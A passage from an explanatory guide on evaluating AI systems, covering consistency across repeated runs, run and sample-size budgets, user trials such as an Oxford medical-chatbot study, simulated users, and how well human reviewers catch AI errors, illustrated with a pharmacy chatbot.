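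| Model | Success on a single attempt | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are a real example of the difference between Agents A and B. Their accuracy differs by one point, but the number of tasks GPT-6 Astra completed on every attempt is more than twice Kimi-K3's. Their published standard errors, which reflect how much success rates vary from task to task, imply an outcome consistency of roughly 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5 for Kimi-K3. Claude Opus 5 is eight points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on single attempts, but the two are almost level on tasks they complete every time.

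This is good evidence that accuracy and consistency don't always go together in current models. It covers only repeated runs, so the findings on rewording, tool faults and stated confidence still depend mostly on the two Princeton benchmarks.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

A sufficiently accurate agent has to be consistent. If accuracy is $a$, outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$, so at 99% accuracy it is at least 0.96, and the chance of 20 successes in a row on a random task is at least 82%. At 80% accuracy, that chance could be as low as 1%. On the office tasks, the best model failed one attempt in three, which supports Rabanser and colleagues' reply that agents are still far from near-perfect accuracy. For a narrow job that a system already gets right 99% of the time, though, the objection is largely correct, and testing time is better spent looking for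 rare, severe failures.

Training can also raise accuracy by making a model more consistent. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B on the office tasks before and after extra training. Its single-attempt accuracy rose clearly, but the share of tasks it completed at least once in five attempts showed no statistically significant change. The training apparently helped mainly with tasks the model could already do sometimes.

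### When variation helps

Variation is useful when someone asks for ten ideas for a shop window, and it can also help with tasks that have a right answer. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding model solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero. In another scaffold, the same model solved 34.4% on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

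Those extra successes are useful only if something can identify them. Programmers often have tests for this. In office work a bad result may look fine, and Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records. Repeating the task can also do damage, for example by paying a refund twice. An evaluator should therefore count "at least one success in five" only where the real workflow includes a dependable check and a way to undo failed attempts. Otherwise, users will experience the single-attempt rate.

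### How many runs to budget

Repeated runs don't replace additional tasks, as the chemical-hazard test by Tunctürk and colleagues showed. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of measured accuracy, for $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, as

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{q}{N}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and $q$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. If the pharmacy can afford to mark 300 replies and wants to know the chatbot's accuracy, it should use 300 enquiries once each. For an agent like A, the standard error would then be 2.3 points, compared with 5.2 points for 60 enquiries run five times. But 300 single runs can't show whether the agent is more like A or B.

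The number of runs therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to find out:

| Question | Rough budget |
|---|---|
| How accurate is the system overall? | One run each on as many tasks as possible |
| How much do its results vary? | Five or more runs each on a random sample of tasks |
| Is a new version two points better on a fixed benchmark of 500 tasks? | About 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each version |
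| Is it one point better? | About 36 runs for each version |
| Does one critical request fail less than once in 20 times? | About 60 runs with no failure |

The third and fourth rows are from Bjarnason and colleagues and are based on a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Detecting an improvement of $\delta$ takes about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs, where $\sigma$ is that standard deviation, so an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs to detect. The last row follows from the rule of three. Five runs are far too few for a critical request, because a request that succeeds only 80% of the time will still pass all five about a third of the time. It takes 14 runs to bring the chance of passing them all below 5%.

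The pharmacy could run all 300 enquiries once, then run a random 60 of them four more times. At two minutes a reply, the repeats would add eight hours of marking to the original ten. The pharmacy could reword half of the repeats the way customers write and leave the other half identical. If the replies to the reworded enquiries vary much more, the chatbot is sensitive to wording. Enquiries about children's doses are worth testing separately, with more repeats.

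### From assisting a person to acting alone

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from an agent as it gets more autonomy. When a person reviews everything the agent does, an inconsistent suggestion is a nuisance, but when the agent acts alone, its failures reach the customer. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be good enough to assist a person but not to replace one. They suggest that organizations set minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must meet before it leaves a closed pilot, but they don't say what the minimums should be.

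For an assistant, the bar can be low. Suppose a pharmacist needs time $c$ to check a draft and time $d$ to write a reply from scratch. If a share $p$ of drafts are good and the pharmacist rewrites the others, using the system takes $c + (1-p)d$ per reply on average, which is less than $d$ whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{d}$$

If checking a draft takes two minutes and writing one takes six, the drafts save time when more than a third are good. This assumes that the pharmacist catches every bad draft, which needs a separate test.

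These are reasonable starting points for the pharmacy, though other organizations will need different figures:

| What the system may do | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Draft replies that a pharmacist checks | A success rate well above the ratio of checking time to writing time |
| Act once a pharmacist approves | The same, and no run in which it acted before approval |
| Act alone where mistakes are easy to undo | A failure rate below the tolerated one with 95% confidence, and 20 clean runs, with varied wording, for each common type of request |
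| Act alone where a mistake could injure someone | All of the above, and a separate test for severe failures, such as 3,000 clean trials for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |

Twenty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14% for that type of request. Repeating requests this way helps catch those that the system handles like Agent B, but the larger test is needed to measure the overall failure rate.

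An agent can also act alone on part of the work. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. The pharmacy could let its system handle request types from the first group and pass the others to staff, if the software can recognize the type from the request. Letting the system hand over requests whenever its confidence is low is riskier, because confidence was a poor indicator of failure on τ-bench.

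The tasks need to be sorted again whenever the model changes. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions of Qwen3.8-27B on 104 bank support tasks, average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the success rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those drops were probably due to chance, but others may have been on tasks that the older version handled well enough to do alone.

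## Testing with the people who will use the system

When a pharmacist tests a chatbot on 300 past enquiries, the messages are already written and a professional judges the replies. A customer using the chatbot has to decide what to tell it, pick out the useful part of its reply and act on it. To find out what goes wrong in these steps, an evaluator has to give the system to people like its intended users and score what they decide.

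### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right level of care, from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also included details that didn't matter. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, and any condition on any list counted as relevant.

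The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

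When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing the level of care and better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of naming one divided by the chance of not naming one) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, nearly half of the control group did.

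The result for the level of care is less conclusive than it seems, because with 600 responses in each group, the trial could have missed an improvement or decline of about five points in people's choices when they used a chatbot.

### Where the information was lost

The transcripts show how often a relevant condition came up at all, which helps to locate the loss:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
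|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the user's chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Accuracy fell about 26 points between the models answering the scenario alone and chatting with users, and at least 34 more between the chat and the users' answers. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, though its lead in conversation could be due to chance.

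Some of the drop from the first row is probably due to the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' lists, so longer answers had more chances to be correct. Users named only 1.33 conditions on average, which puts them at a disadvantage to a model that lists five. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, because the control group were also people and answered the same question under the same rule.

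To study the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

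The second loss happened when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models also made plain mistakes, such as recommending part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same chat.

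One pair of chats concerned a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Both users told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Sudden onset is one of the main warning signs of such a bleed, so the two messages differed in a detail that should change the advice, although Bean and colleagues present the different replies as inconsistency between similar messages. The more serious fault is that GPT-4o reassured the second user without asking how the headache had started.

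People's opinions of the chatbots did not reveal any of this. After the task, the GPT-4o group was more likely than the control group to say they would recommend such models to friends and family for medical purposes, although the control group had named relevant conditions more often.

### Exam questions as a forecast

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a standard medical benchmark would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with user results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Some topics had few questions, such as six for tinnitus and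 ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage, so a weak correlation could have gone unnoticed.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) was a larger experiment that tested models and people on the same questions. Online workers answered 396 exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some with the help of GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. When the models had to answer with a single letter, their accuracy differed from that of the people using them by an average of 21 percentage points across subjects. When the models could answer freely, the difference was 10 points. This is more evidence that forced-choice formats distort results, but removing the format closed only about half of the gap.

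The forecast was worse for individual questions, where the correlation between a model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If the two had differed only by sampling error, the correlation would have been 0.88 or higher. GPT-4o still ranked above the smaller model, but its lead shrank from 25 points when each worked alone to nine when people went straight to the chatbot, and to five when they tried the question themselves first. A buyer might reasonably choose the smaller, cheaper model based on those figures.

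Only 34% of the conversations matched the assumption behind benchmark testing, that the user passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers it and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that its users got wrong. In 36% of these chats the model had given the right answer, in 21% it had given a wrong one, and in the rest it had given no clear answer. Most of these users therefore never had a correct answer to accept or reject. In the Oxford trial, more of the failures came after the model had given a correct answer, possibly because an exam question has one answer, while a set of symptoms has several possible causes.

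The chatbots still helped in these exams. When people answered a question alone and then with a chatbot, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the Oxford control group could search the web, while Chang's participants were not supposed to use other tools when working alone.

### Simulated users and real ones

Testing with people is slow, so many evaluators use simulated users, AI models that play a person in a test conversation. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and let it consult the three chatbots in 300 conversations.

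The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the results for people. They also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten of their answers on the level of care were right or none were. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, people did only two to three points better at choosing the level of care, rather than the ten points expected if simulated patients were a good guide. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise, with ten scenarios per model, but none of their margins of error comes close to including a one-to-one match.

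A similar pattern appears in customer service with a newer model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users playing the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulated users tended to be polite and to supply their details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people.

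Testing with simulated users can also make an agent look worse. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated users ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, so the averages were close. But on the tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people, and on the tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Chance explains part of the second difference, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row will sometimes succeed on another attempt. Replacing one simulated user with another also changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points.

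Averages also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was about 19 percentage points, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A simulated user that always writes the same way can't reveal such gaps.

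Simulated users are more dependable for ranking systems. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four models without knowing which was which, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants put the models in roughly the same overall order as the people did, but they were poor at predicting what a particular person would prefer, and they talked about different topics from those people chose.

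Researchers are trying to build better simulated users. Chang and colleagues trained one on their participants' real conversations, then tested it on questions it had not seen. The correlation between its accuracy and people's rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for chats with GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for chats with the smaller model. Most of the second gain disappears in a fairer comparison, because asking the smaller model each question in free text gave a correlation of 0.61. Better instructions may not be enough either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulated user's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

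*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) sorts users' behaviour into clusters and compares how common each cluster is among real and simulated users. This could show a tester what kinds of customer are missing from the simulation. *SIM-UT* (2026) bases its simulated patients on the populations that working triage chatbots serve, and clinicians reviewed the failures it found. This is a sensible use of simulation because a failure that a clinician confirms is worth fixing even if nobody knows how often it will happen. Developers also train assistants on conversations with simulated users, a practice that *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines. An assistant trained this way may do well with a similar simulated user partly because it was trained with one.

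### Objections to the Oxford result

The models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab, told Science News that the models were already so accurate that improving their medical knowledge would be difficult, and that the problem was their interaction with people. This is convincing for naming conditions, where the models alone scored about 95%, but less convincing for the level of care, where they scored 56% and a better model might well give better advice. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using those models will also do better.

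The participants were also pretending, with only a written description to go on and a payment of £2.25. A person with a real headache can answer any question about it and has a strong reason to decide correctly. But real patients may be frightened or in pain, which the scenarios didn't reproduce. These differences affected the control group too, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison. The scenarios covered mostly familiar illnesses, and British participants could use a good public health website, so chatbots might compare better where the illness is rare or the alternatives are worse.

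The best evidence on the other side comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit health app in the United States described their own symptoms to a chatbot. The researchers, most of them at Google, randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, all built on the company's Gemini models. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before settling on a final list of likely diagnoses, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average. It made no significant difference whether the questions followed a standard medical interview or the model chose them.

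Breda and colleagues also had doctors read 517 of the conversations and write their own lists of up to five diagnoses. The chatbot's lists included the participant's reported diagnosis significantly more often than the doctors' lists did. The doctors had only the chatbot's conversations to work from, and might have done better if they had asked their own questions.

This result suggests that the loss at the start of the conversation is partly a design fault that developers can fix. Critics of the ChatGPT Health triage test had made a similar point about letting chatbots ask questions, and the AAFP commentary on the Oxford trial calls for chatbots that are better at drawing out details patients don't know are relevant. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, so a correct diagnosis in fifth place counted as a success. The Oxford trial scored what people concluded, and its participants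 often missed correct suggestions in shorter lists. Breda's study also had no group without a chatbot, and only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a professional, so it doesn't show that people made better decisions. A trial that combined Breda's interviewing chatbots with Oxford's outcome measure would be more informative than either study.

### Designing a user trial

A pharmacy that wants to know whether its chatbot helps customers can copy much of the Oxford design. It should recruit people who resemble its customers, including older people, carers of small children and people who struggle to write in English. Online recruitment panels are quick but under-represent people who rarely use computers, so the pharmacy should recruit some participants in its shops. To compare groups, it has to recruit enough people in each one, as Seshadri and colleagues did for age and dialect.

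Each participant should get a situation, such as a feverish two-year-old, a bottle of adult painkiller and a shop that closes in ten minutes, rather than a question to copy, because working out what to ask is part of the test. A pharmacist writes down the acceptable decisions beforehand. It helps to pilot the materials with a few people first. After three small pilots, Bean and colleagues changed their instructions and rewrote the scenarios to address the reader as "you".

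The control group should do what customers would do without the chatbot, which might be reading the leaflet, searching the web or ringing the shop. Without this group, nobody can tell whether a 60% success rate is an improvement. Asking people for their own answer before they use the chatbot shows how much it changed their minds. A Chinese trial comparing the DeepSeek chatbot with search engines used this method on 48 scenarios and a planned 6,360 people, according to Syfrah's *NCT07250516* (2025), a copy of its registry entry. But answering first may change how people use the chatbot, as it seems to have done in Chang's experiment, so participants should skip this step if customers will go straight to the chatbot.

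According to the same entry, the organizers planned to exclude anyone who finished in under 360 seconds in the chatbot group, but only those who finished in under 180 seconds in the search group. Tests should avoid using different cut-offs because they can remove more of the careless people from one group than from the other, and so create a difference that the tool did not cause.

The main outcome should be the participant's decision, for example how much medicine they would give or whether they would ring the pharmacist. Testers should count overly cautious mistakes separately from dangerous ones. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people preferred models whose training had made them more flattering. Users can also be wrong about whether they succeeded, and so can automatic checks. Among the conversations that τ-bench's software marked as failures,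 people rated 70.6% as successes. Some of those people may have been right, and others probably could not see that the agent had changed the wrong record.

The formula for the number of benchmark runs, $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$, also gives the number of people needed in each group. Here $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the expected success rate. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$.

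| Difference to detect, with success rates near 50% | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 100 |
| 10 percentage points | 400 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |

Testing each person on a second scenario adds nearly as much information as testing a second person, if the scenarios are different enough. Using more scenarios also matters because a result from ten may not hold for others. A trial of this size is too small to measure how often rare dangerous decisions happen, so the pharmacy still needs its larger test for those.

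Someone should then read the transcript of every conversation that ended in a dangerous decision, then a random sample of perhaps 50 others. For each one, the reader can record, as Bean and colleagues did, whether the first message contained enough information, whether the whole conversation did, whether the advice was right, and whether the user followed it. If the user never gave enough information, the chatbot should ask more questions. If the chatbot gave the right advice and the user didn't follow it, it should probably give one clear recommendation instead of a list. The pharmacy then has to test the revised version on new people, since the first group has seen the scenarios.

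Paying participants costs less than many evaluators might expect. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or about £10.40 a person. At that rate, 800 people spending 20 minutes each would cost the pharmacy £3,200, plus the recruitment company's fees and several days of staff time. To save money, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many versions with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The pharmacy could use simulated users to narrow ten versions of its chatbot to two, then spend the £3,200 on testing those two with people.

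## Measuring how well people catch the system's errors

Many organizations have a person check an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. The pharmacy, for example, could have its chatbot draft replies for a pharmacist to approve. How safe this is depends on how many bad drafts the pharmacist catches.

If a share $e$ of the drafts are bad and the pharmacist catches a share $c$ of those, the share of replies that go out bad is

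$$e(1-c)$$

Suppose 10% of drafts are bad and the pharmacist catches 80% of them. Then 2% of the replies customers receive are bad. A new version produces only 5% bad drafts, but the pharmacist has come to trust it and catches only half of them. Then 2.5% of replies are bad, so customers are worse off with the more accurate chatbot. The new version is an improvement only if the pharmacist catches more than 60% of its errors.

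Checkers can also spoil good outputs. Let $a$ be the system's accuracy, $r$ the share of its wrong outputs that the person puts right, and $w$ the share of its right outputs that the person makes wrong. The accuracy of the two together is

$$a(1-w) + (1-a)r$$

The person therefore improves on the system alone only if $(1-a)r$ is larger than $aw$. A checker who fixes half of the errors cancels that gain by spoiling one correct output in six if the system is 75% accurate, or one in 38 if it is 95% accurate. Over-reliance lowers $r$. Under-reliance, which means rejecting correct outputs, raises $w$ and does more damage as systems become more accurate.

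### Recruiters with a better and a worse assistant

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates with enough mathematical ability for a software job. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so each candidate's true mathematics score was known. Recruiters were randomly assigned to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one. Those with an AI were told roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

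| Assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI made recruiters less accurate than the worse one did, but the evidence is thin. The one-point gap in the table could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, but even there the p-value was only about 0.05. The table does support the weaker claim that a ten-point improvement in the AI's accuracy gained recruiters very little. Given the uncertainty, recruiters with the better AI were somewhere between four points less accurate and two points more accurate than those with the worse one.

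In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) objects that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. For instance, they described the better AI as performing "very well" and the worse one as performing "well", so nobody can tell which words or numbers changed the recruiters' behaviour. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

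Collins also points out that the better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had always followed it. They scored 74%, so they must have overruled at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they also fixed some of its mistakes. Even with the perfect AI, they overruled about 15% of its recommendations. Much of the damage came from recruiters who were paying attention but judged wrongly, although the paper's title suggests they had stopped paying attention.

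The time figures are still a reason for caution. Recruiters with the worse AI spent ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI. This extra time fell from about 12 seconds in the first half of the scored task to about eight in the second, and the whole job took only an hour.

### Why the most accurate system may not be the best partner

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how better advice could lead to worse decisions. In the model, a person can accept the AI's advice or make the effort to find the right answer themselves. They make the effort only when the AI is likely enough to be wrong to justify it. No errors get through with a useless AI, because the person checks everything, or with a perfect AI, because there are none to catch. Improving a very poor system can therefore add errors before further improvement removes them. The model assumes that effort always leads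 to the right answer, but recruiters who worked alone were right only 72% of the time.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a similar choice by simulation, without human participants. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\beta$ points, and solving the problem oneself costs $\lambda$. If the person is right with probability $h$ when working alone, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is at least

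$$h - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

For someone who is always right alone, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 75%. If a mistake loses nine points instead of one, the threshold rises to 95%. Below the threshold the person ignores the AI, so extra accuracy on those cases doesn't help. A model that is less accurate overall, but more often right on the cases where people accept its answer, could work better with people.

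The simulations support this less well than the theory does. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximize the expected score of the person and AI together, which gives right answers more credit when confidence is higher. On data about deaths in hospital, this raised a simple model's expected score from 0.694 to 0.760 and lowered its accuracy by 0.4 points. But the score based on counting right and wrong decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765. That score fell in all eight comparisons on real data and rose only on artificial examples. This evidence doesn't justify buying a less accurate system.

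### Doctors with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 study in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

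The doctors with GPT-4 apparently failed to use much of what it could offer. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the researchers had refined its prompt and clinicians had already summarized the cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial did not measure why the doctors fell short. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

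The result doesn't hold for every medical task. In a later trial, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case.

To find out what doctors do when a chatbot is wrong, researchers have to give them advice that is known to contain errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to judge its output. They worked through six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those with error-free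 advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. There was no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Experience only partly protects people from following a system's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong.

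A warning may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the planted-error design in 2026 with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a colour-coded rating of its advice on each case, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two cues together, so we can't tell how much each one helped.

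### When the pair beats both

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring systems could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

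The average combines two groups of tasks with opposite results. Where people alone did better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but where the AI alone did better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People were 81% accurate at classifying birds, and 90% with the AI. They were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so many tasks have probably moved from the first group to the second.

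The experiments may also have been unfair to people. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that a typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which decisions were right. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. No study varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Still, the pharmacy could easily give feedback by telling pharmacists each week which errors they missed.

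People add less to the accuracy of newer models. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and more than 420 people on 1,886 questions from nine sources. A program chose between the person's answer and the model's based on how confident each was. The chosen answers were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. Even a perfect way of choosing would have reached only about 78%.

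Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right, but by only 5.3 points where they were wrong, which could be chance. People mostly learned to accept good answers and got little better at rejecting bad ones.

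What people see while checking can affect how many errors they catch. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help for people checking facts the model was unsure about. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Other forms of help raised accuracy more when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI answers against a document caught fewer errors when they also saw an AI-written explanation. Those who saw selected passages from the document tended to rely on the AI too little. The pharmacy could show the pharmacist the relevant page of the leaflet beside each draft and leave out the chatbot's argument for its answer.

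People sometimes trust AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams that worked with AI failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But the second figure rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. This is a reason to be cautious about warnings from other AI models, which may share the first model's mistakes.

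### The argument that accuracy can backfire

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a legal paper unrelated to the medical study of the same name, criticize regulators for treating accuracy as the main remedy for fabricated answers. They describe an "accuracy paradox" in which people check less as measured accuracy rises, because they take a good average as a reason to accept a particular answer. They also argue that training favours fluent, confident wording, which makes the remaining errors harder to notice, and that showing users accuracy figures can mislead them. They do not oppose improving accuracy, and they rely on reasoning and other people's studies rather than new data.

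Some evidence supports the claim that people check less. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application with the better AI, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people with access to AI checked facts less and did worse on medical questions. However, that study compared having AI with not having it, so it did not test whether people check less with a better AI than with a worse one.

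It is plausible but poorly tested that people then catch a smaller share of the errors. The doctors and radiologists clearly missed many errors, but in each of those experiments, everyone given flawed advice saw the same share of errors. None of the experiments above reports the share of errors people caught with both a more accurate system and a less accurate one.

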